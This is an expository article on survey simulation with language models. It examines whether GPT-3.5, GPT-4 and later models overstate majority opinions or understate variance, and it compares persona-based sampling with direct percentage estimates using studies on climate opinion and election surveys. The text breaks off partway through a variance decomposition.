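# Do more capable language models give more extreme predictions of public opinion? GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and their successors

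## How a language model predicts a survey, and what "more extreme" means

Survey simulation means using large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict how a population would answer a poll. A researcher gives the model a question, the answer options and a description of the population, and the model predicts the share of people who would choose each option. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) list the usual reasons for doing this: to test a questionnaire before fieldwork, to estimate the answers of groups with too few respondents in a poll, and sometimes to replace the poll entirely.

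In some experiments, more capable models predict survey answers more accurately. In others, newer or more heavily trained models greatly overestimate how many people choose the most common answer. A single model can produce both results, depending on how a researcher questions it and which error the researcher measures.

Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced the idea of the silicon sample, a set of simulated people who stand in for a real sample. In 2023 they gave the backgrounds of real participants in large American surveys to OpenAI's GPT-3, one person at a time, and checked how closely its answers matched the participants'. *Framework-based qualitative analysis of free responses of Large Language Models* (Amirova, Fteropoulli and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to interviews with heart patients and found that GPT-3.5's answers covered much the same themes as the patients' but were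 not faithful enough to replace them.

### Three ways of asking

A simulated respondent is a model's answer to a survey question, given as if by a person described in a persona prompt. Amirova and colleagues, for example, wrote a persona for Linda, a 77-year-old woman with heart failure and rheumatoid arthritis who lives in the countryside. For political polls, researchers more often list traits such as age, sex, race, education, income and party. They repeat the question for many personas and count the answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) drew 100 personas in the proportions of a Pew Research Center survey, put each question to GPT-4o once per persona, and tallied the answers.

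The tally rests on the assumption that each call works like a random draw from the people who fit the description. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and normally picks each token at random according to probabilities it has just computed. If 70 percent of the people who match a persona would choose option A, repeated calls with that persona should return A about seven times in ten. Jang and colleagues ran each pair of persona and question fifty times, and for 57 percent of the pairs they got the same answer every time.

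Using next-token probabilities avoids the randomness of sampling answers. The researcher labels the options A, B and C and reads off the probability that the model gives each letter before it writes one. Suppose these are 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. Dividing each by their sum, 0.90, gives a predicted distribution of 60, 30 and 10 percent. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) describes practical problems with this method. The reply may start with "My answer is" instead of a letter, and some providers reveal only the twenty most likely tokens, so an option outside those twenty gets no probability. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that these probabilities are also usually much more concentrated on a few answers than real opinion is.

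In the third method, the direct estimate, the researcher asks the model what percentage of a population would choose each option, without simulating individuals. Bang and colleagues used direct estimates for thirteen of the sixteen models they tested. The three smallest struggled to write sensible percentages, so for those the team used next-token probabilities under a persona prompt. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) call the simulation of individuals "emulation" and the direct estimate "estimation", and they attribute much of the disagreement among earlier studies to a failure to distinguish the two.

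Some methods are hybrids. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, also had models write thirty answers in a single response, as if thirty people had replied. Ahnert and colleagues had models estimate a distribution for each persona and then averaged over personas. They compared eight variants across 32 million simulated answers and found significant differences in how well the results matched human data. A finding about "GPT-4 on surveys" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method the researchers used.

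### Base models, post-training and preference training

Developers first train a language model on trillions of tokens to predict the next token in a text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and treats an instruction as more text to continue. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a 1961 convention on plant varieties. To poll such a model, a researcher has to write the survey as a document for it to continue. Grief-Albert and colleagues wrote the opening of an interview transcript in which the participant states, say, that they are a Democrat. The interviewer then asks the survey question, and the model continues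 the transcript with the participant's answer. A second model sorted the free-text replies into the survey's options.

Post-training is everything developers do to the model after that. Lambert divides it into three kinds. Instruction tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but on requests paired with good replies, so the model learns to reply and then stop. InstructGPT, the early OpenAI system on which GPT-3.5 was built, used roughly 13,000 such examples written by people, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), while modern systems often use millions. Preference training comes next and mostly affects style and other qualities that are hard to write down as rules. The newest kind, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has the model attempt tasks whose results a program can check, such as code that must pass a test, and reinforces the attempts that succeed.

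In preference training, people compare several replies to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies. Developers then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model, as a statistical review also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. Both methods change the training goal. In the earlier stages, the model learns to imitate text that many people wrote. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model on its own outputs to maximize a reward, according to *Controllable AI* (2026). That reward does not require the model to split its answers 60 to 30 to 10 when the public does.

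### What "more capable" mixes together

At least four things can differ between an older model and a newer one, so calling GPT-4 "more capable" than GPT-3.5 is too broad to explain survey errors, though it is fair enough for most purposes.

A model's size is its number of adjustable parameters. Pretraining compute is the amount of calculation the developer used to train the base model, and it grows with both the model's size and the amount of training text. *From Tokens To Agents* reports that research consistently finds that more parameters, more text and more compute all improve a model's performance.

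A model trained on newer data may have read the results of the poll it is supposed to predict, in which case a good score is evidence of memory. To guard against this, Bang and colleagues collected 250 questions from polls conducted between 1 October and 6 November 2026, after developers had finished training every model in the test. Newer data can also make a model worse at predicting an older survey. Grief-Albert and colleagues scored models trained on text up to 2024 or 2025 against a Pew survey from 2019, and they acknowledge that opinion may have changed in between.

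Models also differ in the amount and kind of post-training, which a developer can change without changing the base model. Jang and colleagues compared one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, with two descendants, one trained on trillions of further tokens of ordinary text and code, the other tuned to follow instructions. The extra text did not harm the model's ability to give answers in requested proportions, but the instruction tuning badly damaged it. This is good evidence that "more training" has no single effect on concentration. Outsiders cannot run the same experiment on the strongest commercial models, because their developers do not release the base versions. Comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 can show that predictions changed, but not which difference between the models changed them.

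### Four things that go by the name "extreme"

In this literature, a prediction can be extreme even when the opinions it predicts are moderate. A silicon sample in which every person "somewhat agrees" is extreme because real people never agree that uniformly.

Suppose that in an invented survey, 60 percent of the public choose A, 30 percent B and 10 percent C. The simplest kind of extreme prediction gives the majority answer too large a share, such as 75 percent for A. All three ways of asking can produce this error.

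Researchers also complain that simulated people's answers vary too little, usually about questions answered on a scale, where they can compute a standard deviation. Spread and average can be wrong independently. On a ten-point scale, a silicon sample can have exactly the right mean even if nearly every answer is at that mean. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared silicon samples with answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The samples had on average only 23 to 24 percent of the real standard deviation, and their answers varied too little on every item. They came closest on homosexuality, a contested question in Singapore, preserving about two thirds of the variance.

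A third error is exaggerating the gap between groups. Suppose the 60 percent who choose A are made up of 70 percent of one party and 50 percent of another party of equal size. A model that predicts 85 and 35 percent gets the overall figure right but widens the gap from 20 points to 50, an error that checking the national total would not catch. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the distances between six American groups, among them Democrats, Republicans and Protestants. When post-trained models simulated individuals, the distances were about twice as large as in the real survey. Base models shrank them to about 70 percent of their true size.

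Finally, the exaggeration may lie in an experimental effect. Social scientists often show two versions of a text to two random halves of a sample and compare the answers. They commonly report the result as Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_1 - \text{mean}_2}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Too little spread inflates d. If the real averages on a five-point scale are 3.2 and 3.0, with a standard deviation of 1, then d is 0.2, a small effect. A simulation that reproduces both averages but has only a quarter of the spread gives a d of 0.8, which psychologists call large. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, identify this as a reason why simulated experiments exaggerate effects. Across 25 effects from eight studies, the frontier models they tested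 missed the true d by 1.25 to 3.90 on average, while a model they had trained to reproduce human variation missed by 0.22. An exaggerated d therefore doesn't prove that a model overstates how far a message moves people, because the error may come entirely from a standard deviation that is too small.

### Measuring concentration and accuracy

Write $p_i$ for the real share of option $i$ and $q_i$ for the predicted share, both as fractions of 1, and let $m$ be the survey's most common answer. The majority overestimate, in percentage points, is

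$$100\,(q_m - p_m).$$

It is positive when the model puts too many people behind the majority answer and negative when it puts too few there. Total variation distance takes in all the options:

$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

This measure runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and equals the fraction of people who would have to move to another option for the prediction to match the survey. Meister and colleagues report that, averaged over their three sets of questions, a forecast of equal shares for every option missed by 0.36, and a forecast that put everybody behind the true majority answer missed by about 0.71. Thirty random draws from the true distribution missed by 0.115 because of sampling error alone.

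Suppose an older model predicts 35/33/32 for the invented survey and a newer model predicts 75/20/5. The table gives both measures and two more, defined below.

| | A / B / C (percent) | Majority overestimate (points) | Total variation distance | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 60 / 30 / 10 | – | – | 1.30 | – |
| Older model | 35 / 33 / 32 | −25 | 0.25 | 1.58 | 0.26 |
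| Newer model | 75 / 20 / 5 | +15 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

The newer model is more extreme, overstating the majority by 15 points where its predecessor understated it by 25. It is also more accurate, since its errors add up to 0.15 against 0.25. The older model gave each option close to one third, so it was hardly predicting anything. A model that starts to identify the answer people favour has to move weight towards it, and the newer model moved too much but still ended up closer to the survey result. Researchers need to measure accuracy and extremeness separately, because from this pair they could correctly conclude either that newer models exaggerate, if they reported only the majority share, or that newer models improve, if they reported only the distance.

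The majority overestimate has a blind spot of its own. Consider a model that predicts 20/75/5 and so backs the wrong favourite. Its forecast is exactly as lopsided as the newer model's, yet its majority overestimate is −40 points, which on its own looks like excessive caution. Entropy catches the lopsidedness:

$$H(q) = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i.$$

Entropy is zero when everyone gives the same answer and largest when all options are equally popular (1.58 bits for three options). It doesn't depend on the order of the options, so 20/75/5 and 75/20/5 both score 0.99, well below the survey's 1.30. Entropy therefore can't show that one of the two predictions has the wrong winner, but total variation distance can, and for that prediction it is 0.45.

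Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is a second measure of misfit:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

KL divergence is zero when the prediction matches the survey, and it penalizes a model most for giving almost no probability to an answer that people choose. A forecast of 75/25/0 has the same total variation distance as the newer model's 75/20/5 (0.15), but its KL divergence is infinite because it gives zero probability to an option that one person in ten picked. Studies that use KL divergence will therefore penalize an overconfident model more heavily than studies that use total variation distance, even when the predictions are identical.

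Some researchers correct a prediction before they score it. Rescaling raises every predicted share to the power $1/T$ and divides by the total, so that the shares again add up to 1:

$$q_i' = \frac{q_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}.$$

The number $T$ is the temperature, the setting that also controls how random a chatbot's wording is. Values above 1 flatten the distribution and values below 1 sharpen it. With $T = 1.5$, the newer model's 75/20/5 becomes roughly 63/26/10, and its distance from the survey drops from 0.15 to 0.04. On real data, Meister and colleagues halved the error of GPT-4's next-token probabilities this way, from 0.55 to 0.27. In certain tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o gave its top option odds of more than a million to one over the runner-up. They calculate that turning such odds into a 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

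Rescaling never changes the order of the options, so it can't correct a model that gives the highest probability to the wrong one. It can also make a model that gives the options nearly equal probabilities look better than it is. With $T = 0.07$, the older model's 35/33/32 becomes 58.5/25.2/16.3, only 0.06 away from the survey. A temperature that low magnifies gaps of one or two points, which may be just noise, and it works here only because I chose it knowing the survey's answer.

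## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on American views of global warming

Researchers at Yale and George Mason University have surveyed Americans about global warming since 2008 in a national poll, Climate Change in the American Mind. *Can large language models estimate public opinion about global warming?* (Lee, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used the 2017 and 2021 polls to compare GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. GPT-4 was more accurate but not consistently more extreme, and it was less extreme than GPT-3.5 when the prompts included facts about each person's engagement with the issue.

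### Personas with and without facts about the issue

Lee and colleagues gave the models personas and instructed them to answer as interviewees. The George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's summary for general readers, *Can large language models estimate public opinion about global warming?* (2024), gives an example that begins "You are a Black female aged between 30-44" and ends by asking whether she believes global warming is happening. Some prompts contained only demographic traits such as age, gender and ethnicity, while others also included how important the person finds global warming, how often they discuss it with family and friends, and whether they are aware of the scientific consensus. Using both kinds of persona with both models produced four silicon samples for each survey year.

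Given only demographic traits, the models predicted that nearly everyone in the United States believes global warming is happening. The real figure is about 73 percent of adults, so the overestimate was close to the maximum possible 27 points. The added facts brought the predictions much closer to the survey results, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. The patterns were similar for questions about what causes global warming and how worried people are about it.

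The models did reproduce how people had voted in presidential elections. One plausible reason for the difference is that a persona tends to give the most likely answer for its group, which distorts the total less when groups disagree. In an election, some groups lean heavily to one candidate and some to the other, so the total stays mixed even if every simulated member of a group votes the same way. But in most groups a majority believes in global warming, so if every persona gives its group's majority answer, almost all of them say they believe in it.

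### Which model was more extreme

The George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication describes whether the real survey or one of the four silicon samples had the highest bar for each answer in the charts of results.

| Answer | Highest share in 2017 | Highest share in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming is happening: "yes" | GPT-4, demographics only | GPT-3.5, demographics only |
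| Global warming is happening: "no" | GPT-4, with added facts | GPT-4, with added facts |
| "Very worried" | GPT-3.5, demographics only | GPT-4, demographics only |
| "Somewhat worried" | GPT-3.5, demographics only | GPT-3.5, demographics only |

When the models were given only demographics, which one predicted higher percentages depended on the year and the question. GPT-4 predicted more people saying yes in 2017, and GPT-3.5 predicted more in 2021. For "very worried", GPT-3.5 was higher in 2017 and GPT-4 was higher in 2021. The swap on the yes-or-no question means little, because both models' predictions were near 100 percent and had little room to differ.

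With the added facts, GPT-4 gave more "no" answers than GPT-3.5 in both years. Its "don't know" share was slightly higher too, so its share of "yes" answers, the majority view, must have been lower. It also gave more "no" answers than the real respondents did. So on whether global warming is happening, GPT-4 was the more extreme model only in 2017, and only when it was given demographics alone.

Later models can reach the same ceiling. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which each model played an assigned role and answered a question about its level of concern over climate change 100 times. In the comparison human survey, 49 percent of people were highly concerned, 25 percent moderately and 26 percent hardly or not at all. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, three Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Flash all gave a highly concerned answer every time,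 so each overestimated the highly concerned share by 51 points. Because the oldest model already scores the maximum, this test can't show whether its successors have become more extreme.

### Reading the accuracy figures

Lee and colleagues reported that GPT-4, when given both the demographics and the added facts, was between 53 and 91 percent accurate, depending on the belief or attitude it was predicting. Accuracy here normally means the share of individual respondents whose answer the model matched, not how closely it matched the overall distribution of answers.

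The two can even pull in opposite directions. Take a question to which 73 percent of people answer yes, and a model that knows nothing useful about any individual. If it says yes for everybody, it matches 73 percent of respondents, although the distribution it predicts is badly wrong, with a total variation distance of 0.27. If it instead says yes at random 73 percent of the time, its distribution is right on average, but it matches fewer individuals:

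$$0.73^2 + 0.27^2 \approx 0.61.$$

A model can therefore score higher on individual accuracy with the extreme prediction than with the realistic one. A score of 91 percent on this question would show that the model had learned a good deal about who says no. A score of 53 percent would be worse than always answering "yes", though it would be respectable on a question with four evenly divided options. The range is hard to judge without knowing what a constant answer would score on each question.

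A model can raise its individual accuracy by predicting the majority answer more often. With the added facts, GPT-4 improved while giving the minority answer more often than GPT-3.5 did, which suggests that it used the facts to identify doubters, though it predicted somewhat too many.

### How much the added facts give away

Someone who thinks global warming is important, talks about it often and believes that scientists agree about it almost certainly thinks it is happening. In *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that giving a model such facts can make its prediction circular, because they correlate so closely with the answer it is supposed to predict. They also point out that researchers usually don't have this information about each person. Researchers would have to survey people to get it, and the same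 survey could ask whether they think global warming is happening.

The question about scientific consensus is the one most closely related to whether respondents think global warming is happening. The National Center for Science Education's *Climate Change in the American Mind* reports that in the December 2024 survey, 57 percent of respondents said most scientists think global warming is happening, 21 percent said scientists disagree a lot, 3 percent said most scientists think it is not happening, and 19 percent didn't know enough to say. A model that predicted people's belief in global warming from this answer alone would do fairly well, but it would predict too many doubters, since some people who think scientists disagree still believe the world is warming. That may be why GPT-4 predicted a larger share of "no" answers than the survey found, although Lee and colleagues' results don't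 isolate the effect of any single fact about respondents.

An experiment on a different subject, facial recognition, suggests how much such facts can contribute to accurate predictions. *Evaluating Silicon Sampling* (Ma, 2025) used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 to simulate 6,076 people from China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States who had answered a survey about the technology. The personas included demographic traits, facts about the person's experience with and opinions of facial recognition, or both. Ma measured agreement with each person's real answer using weighted kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalizes large misses more than small ones.

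With demographics alone, the models scored between −0.02 and 0.06, so they could barely predict which individuals accepted the technology. They scored 0.25 to 0.42 with the facts alone and 0.37 to 0.45 with both. For GPT-4o, adding demographics to the facts raised the score by no more than 0.02 on any question. Agreement was only moderate even though the facts included whether the person considered facial recognition useful and reliable, which is again close to asking whether they accept it.

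Ma also found that the three models differed little once they were given the relevant facts, and concluded that the choice of model may matter less than the prompt. Those models all belong to roughly the same generation, so this doesn't contradict the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But the result of comparing two models can depend on what the prompt contains. In Lee and colleagues' study, GPT-4's clear advantage on extremeness appeared when the prompt included informative facts. GPT-4 therefore seems to have improved more at drawing inferences from a description than at spreading answers realistically in general.

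The comparison can't show which part of GPT-4's development produced that ability. The two surveys also aren't independent tests of the general claim, because they covered the same population and topic four years apart, and the popular answer was the same both times.

### Six later models and the survey of December 2024

Kim and colleagues used the same survey series to test newer models. They simulated 978 respondents from the December 2024 wave with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and four smaller open models (Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 14B and Gemma-3 4B). The personas included age, race, gender, education, income, region, religiosity, political ideology and party, but not the facts about engagement that Lee and colleagues had added. Each model answered 20 questions once per persona, by number, for a planned total of 117,360 answers. Kim and colleagues then compared each simulated answer with the real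 respondent's answer to measure the size and direction of the error.

The simulated answers had 27.9 percent less variance than the real ones, averaged over the 20 questions. This figure understates the loss for a typical model because it pools the answers of all six models, so disagreement between them adds to the variance. When the question was how often people hear about global warming in the media, GPT-4o gave the top answer, 5, for every persona, while Gemma-3 averaged 2.21. The pooled answers had only 10 percent less variance than the real ones, even though GPT-4o's had none. The average loss is about 43 percent for GPT-4o and 21 percent for GPT-5 when calculated separately from the published standard deviations.

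The table compares those two models with the real respondents on five of the questions. Each cell gives the average answer, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Question, with the top of its scale | Respondents | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether global warming is happening (3) | 2.59 (0.73) | 2.72 (0.67) | 2.88 (0.74) |
| How worried the person is (4) | 2.75 (1.03) | 2.98 (0.96) | 3.09 (0.93) |
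| How much it will harm them personally (4) | 2.38 (1.02) | 2.58 (0.56) | 2.85 (0.80) |
| Whether scientists agree that it is happening (4) | 3.06 (1.21) | 3.55 (0.84) | 3.24 (0.95) |
| How often they hear about it in the media (5) | 3.66 (1.23) | 5.00 (0.00) | 4.05 (1.21) |

GPT-4o came fairly close on whether global warming is happening, even though its personas included no facts about engagement. Omitting those facts therefore doesn't necessarily produce the near-unanimity that Lee and colleagues found. But Llama-3 gave the top answer for all 977 personas it simulated on this question.

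The row on scientific agreement helps explain why the added facts helped GPT-4 so much. Without information about a person's view of the consensus, most of the six models overestimated how many people know of it. Llama-3 averaged 3.95 out of 4, so nearly all its personas chose the top answer. Supplying the person's real view corrects this error, which would otherwise affect the model's other answers.

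GPT-5's answers varied more than GPT-4o's on 13 of the 20 questions, but this may not mean that the newer model is less concentrated, because GPT-5 ran at temperature 1, the only setting it permits, while the other models ran at temperature 0. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of temperature by asking the other five models the questions without a persona at settings from 0.1 to 1.0, and the models' answers hardly changed. However, they did not run this test with personas and could not run GPT-5 at lower temperatures.

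The second problem may be larger. The models were instructed to answer every question with a number from 1 to 6, and GPT-5 sometimes answered 6 when the scale ended at 3 or 4. Even a few such errors can make the answers look much more varied than they are. On a four-point scale where the valid answers average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.80, two stray sixes in every hundred answers would raise the standard deviation to about 0.90. The errors also affect GPT-5's averages. On the averages as published, neither model is clearly better, with GPT-4o closer to the respondents on ten questions, GPT-5 closer on nine, and one tie.

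### Differences between groups

Kim and colleagues' main conclusion is that the models understate the diversity of American opinion, overestimating concern among less concerned groups and underestimating it among more concerned ones. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, real women were 0.043 more concerned than otherwise similar men, while simulated women were only 0.021 more concerned. All six models underestimated women's concern.

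The models widened the gap between moderates and very conservative people by more than 40 percent. Very conservative people scored 0.177 below moderates in the real survey and 0.254 below them in the simulations. The gap between moderates and very liberal people was slightly smaller in the simulations, at 0.097 compared with 0.115 in the survey. A set of answers can therefore have too little overall spread and still exaggerate one political division.

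The studies also report different results for Black Americans. The George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication reports that even the best combination, GPT-4 with demographics and added facts, underestimated how many non-Hispanic Black Americans believe that global warming is happening. *Can Large Language Models Capture Public Opinion about Global Warming?* (Lee, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes an underestimate of their worry instead. In the December 2024 data, by contrast, the models overestimated Black respondents' concern by 0.030 relative to White respondents with similar traits.

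Kim and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to gender. In their survey, Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men, but the models predicted that the women would be more concerned, as they did for White and Hispanic Americans. The average error for Black respondents therefore depends on how many of them are women. It also depends on which traits the prompt includes. When race was the only trait, the models underestimated Black respondents relative to White ones. When the prompt included every trait except political ideology, the difference nearly vanished, and the overestimate appeared only with the full persona. So a finding that "GPT-4 underestimates Black Americans" may reflect the prompt as much as the model.

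The more detailed subgroup results are fragile. Kim and colleagues report that the models underestimated very conservative Black men by 0.19 and overestimated very conservative Black women by 0.05. Their sample had 105 Black respondents and 89 very conservative respondents of all races, so it must have included few very conservative Black respondents. They tested many such combinations without correcting for the number of tests, and describe the whole analysis as exploratory.

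### Too much majority or too much concern

On most questions about global warming, the majority answer is also the more concerned one. A model that exaggerates majorities and a model that overestimates public concern about the climate will therefore both overestimate the share of Americans who think global warming is happening. Lee and colleagues' main result, a prediction of nearly 100 percent against a survey figure of 73 percent, fits both explanations.

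A few questions in Kim and colleagues' data help to test whether the models simply exaggerated the most typical answer. GPT-4o's average was higher than the respondents' on 19 of the 20 questions, and GPT-5's on 18. On how much global warming will harm them personally, the median respondent chose 2 on the four-point scale, while the median answer from both GPT-4o and GPT-5 was 3. Real people also reported discussing the subject less than the simulated ones did, with a median of 2 against GPT-5's 3. If the models had simply exaggerated the most typical answer, their personas' answers would have clustered around 2 on both questions, but they shifted towards greater engagement.

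At least part of the error in these studies is thus a lean towards climate concern. Comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on this one topic can't separate that lean from a general pull towards the majority. Separating them requires polls on many subjects, including questions where a model favours the unpopular answer.

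## Simulated individuals against direct estimates of percentages

The way researchers question a model can also make its predictions extreme, and this effect is easier to isolate than a lean towards climate concern. If they ask the same model the same questions in two ways, its knowledge and political lean stay fixed, so any difference in the spread of its predictions must come from the method.

### An early test with ChatGPT

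In 2023 a team of political scientists had ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 Turbo, answer as 7,530 people who took the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, in 2016 or 2020. Each persona included the person's age, race, gender, marital status, education, income, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics. The model rated social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and the team compared its ratings of 11 groups with the respondents' own.

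Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the real average. That is a loose standard, but the model also got the order of the groups from coldest to warmest mostly right. Its ratings varied too little, especially for racial and religious groups.

Simulated answers that vary too little can lead researchers to plan a study with too few respondents. Suppose they want to test whether the gap between partisans' ratings of their own side and of the other side has grown since 2012. It grew by 7.8 points in the real data, with a standard deviation of 31.4, and by 12.5 points in ChatGPT's data, with a standard deviation of 16.1. Based on ChatGPT's figures, researchers would need only 33 partisans to detect the change with near certainty, but based on the real figures they would need about 300. The required sample grows with the square of the standard deviation, so ChatGPT's standard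 deviation, roughly half the real one, accounts for a nearly fourfold error. The exaggerated growth accounts for the rest.

The team also ran regressions, which estimate how ratings change with one trait, such as age or party, when the other traits stay the same. Forty-eight percent of the coefficients from the simulated data differed significantly from those from the human data. About a third of these had the opposite sign, so a trait that went with warmer ratings among real people went with colder ratings among simulated ones, or the reverse.

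Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys*, also found too little variety in GPT-3.5's answers to questions about income inequality and gender roles. They reran the experiment with GPT-4 and got similar or worse results, with many answers missing. But every answer in both experiments came from a simulated individual, so neither could show whether the models lacked accurate information about public opinion or only reproduced it poorly.

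### The same questions asked both ways

*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) tested both methods on one model, OpenAI's small and cheap GPT-4o-mini. It used 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults, and sorted the respondents into 20 groups by ideology (five levels), gender (man or woman) and race (white or non-white), giving 1,680 combinations of question and group.

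To simulate individuals, Gong and colleagues asked the model to represent "an individual selected at random" from a group such as conservative white women. The model wrote one sentence about the person's beliefs and then chose a score on the question's scale. The researchers sent each prompt 20 times and counted how often the model chose each score. For the direct estimate, they asked the model once what proportion of the group would choose each score, and it again wrote a one-sentence justification before answering.

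The same model's answers varied far too little when it simulated individuals and slightly too much when it estimated percentages directly. On average, the standard deviation was 0.423 lower than the real one for the simulated individuals and 0.042 higher for the direct estimates, in points on each question's own scale. For comparison, a yes-or-no question with a 60/40 split has a standard deviation of 0.49.

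The direct estimate also matched the whole distribution of answers better in 77.3 percent of the combinations. Gong and colleagues measured the match by how far the predicted answers would have to move along the response scale, on average, to reproduce the survey result. The direct estimates were off by roughly 9 percent of the scale's length and the simulated individuals by roughly 20 percent.

Much of the missing spread came from combinations in which all 20 individuals gave the same answer. If 60 percent of a group choose A and 40 percent choose B, the chance that 20 random members all agree is

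$$0.6^{20} + 0.4^{20} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about one in 27,000. The small number of calls can't explain the result either. Twenty random answers from that group would have a typical standard deviation of about 0.48, almost the same as the group's own. They would, however, miss the true percentage by about nine points on average, so part of the direct estimate's advantage in overall fit comes from comparing it with such a small sample.

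Simulated individuals did better in some cases where the real group was nearly unanimous. If 97 percent of a group oppose a policy, twenty simulated individuals who all oppose it give an estimate of 100 percent, which is off by three points, while a more moderate direct estimate of 88 percent is off by nine. A researcher who tested only questions on which groups were nearly unanimous could therefore conclude that simulating individuals is the better method.

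Direct estimates corrected the spread of opinion more fully than they corrected the average. Their average answer was still off by about 15 percent of the scale's length, and the error was largest for very conservative groups, so asking for percentages doesn't remove a model's misconceptions about what a group thinks.

The errors in the direct estimates were fairly predictable. Gong and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict them from the wording of the question and the group. On new questions, it explained 53 percent of the variation in overall error and 69 percent of the variation in the error of the spread. A researcher could therefore tell in advance which direct estimates to distrust. For simulated individuals, the same approach did worse than assuming the average error every time.

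GPT-4o-mini's training data ran to October 2023, seven months after the survey's release, but Gong and colleagues think it unlikely that the data included results broken down by these groups. If it did, memorization would probably have helped the direct estimates more, since a published table gives the percentages. This could inflate the gap in accuracy, but it wouldn't explain why the simulated individuals all gave the same answer.

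### Why individual answers pile up on one option

Suppose that 60 percent of a group choose A and 40 percent choose B, and that a model has learned these percentages correctly. A researcher sends it the same persona prompt 100 times. If each reply were drawn at random from those percentages, about 60 replies would be A and 40 would be B. But if the model gives the persona's most likely answer each time, all 100 replies are A. The prediction then overestimates the majority by 40 points, even though the model had learned the correct percentages.

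A group split 51/49 would also become 100/0, as would one split 99/1. The tally then contains no information about the size of the majority, and rescaling can't restore it because a share of zero stays zero at every temperature.

Simulated individuals can exaggerate a group's majority even when the model doesn't always give the most likely answer. If its answer probabilities are more extreme than its knowledge warrants, by as much as a temperature of 0.25 would make them, a group that splits 60/40 comes out as 84/16.

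Researchers sometimes set a model's temperature to 0, which makes it always write its most probable token. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) did this for their simulations in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*. In a pilot study with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, they compared personas that each picked one option with personas that each stated a percentage for every option. The stated percentages, averaged over the personas, were consistently closer to the real survey. When each persona picked one option, the answers often clustered on a single option and left others with no votes. Raising the number of personas from 30 to 100 hardly helped. Each persona in this test was based on one trait, such as being female, so the extra personas added little that could change the model's answers.

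The same thing happens at ordinary temperatures. Jang and colleagues ran their tests at temperature 1 and found that GPT-4o often repeated one answer for a persona. They also told the model to answer A with probability 70 percent and B with probability 30 percent. In 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70 and 30 percent.

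Having the model follow a sampling procedure, such as picking a random number from 1 to 100 and answering A if it is 70 or less, does not solve the problem. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random number in that range, it picked 42 in 78 percent of calls, so the procedure would also mostly return A. Step-by-step sampling instructions missed the targets by an average total variation distance of 0.48, compared with 0.03 when the model described the distribution.

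The gap was smaller on real opinions, where the model has to estimate the percentages as well as express them. On 100 questions from Pew surveys, GPT-4o's personas had an error of 0.46 against the real distribution, while its direct estimates had an error of 0.22. The direct estimates were still better when the personas were given the traits of people who had answered each question, so poorly chosen personas weren't the main cause of the larger error.

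Jang and colleagues cut the personas' error by 21 percent by changing the order of the options and the wording of the question from call to call. The model still tended to give one fixed answer to each version of the prompt, but different versions led to different answers. This variation can bring the total closer to the survey, but it doesn't necessarily reflect why people disagree.

Personas with more varied traits also produce more varied totals. If $Y$ is a person's answer as a number and $x$ is the description in the persona, the variance of opinion in a population is

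$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}(\text{E}[Y \mid x]) + \text{E}[\text{Var}(Y \mid x)].$$

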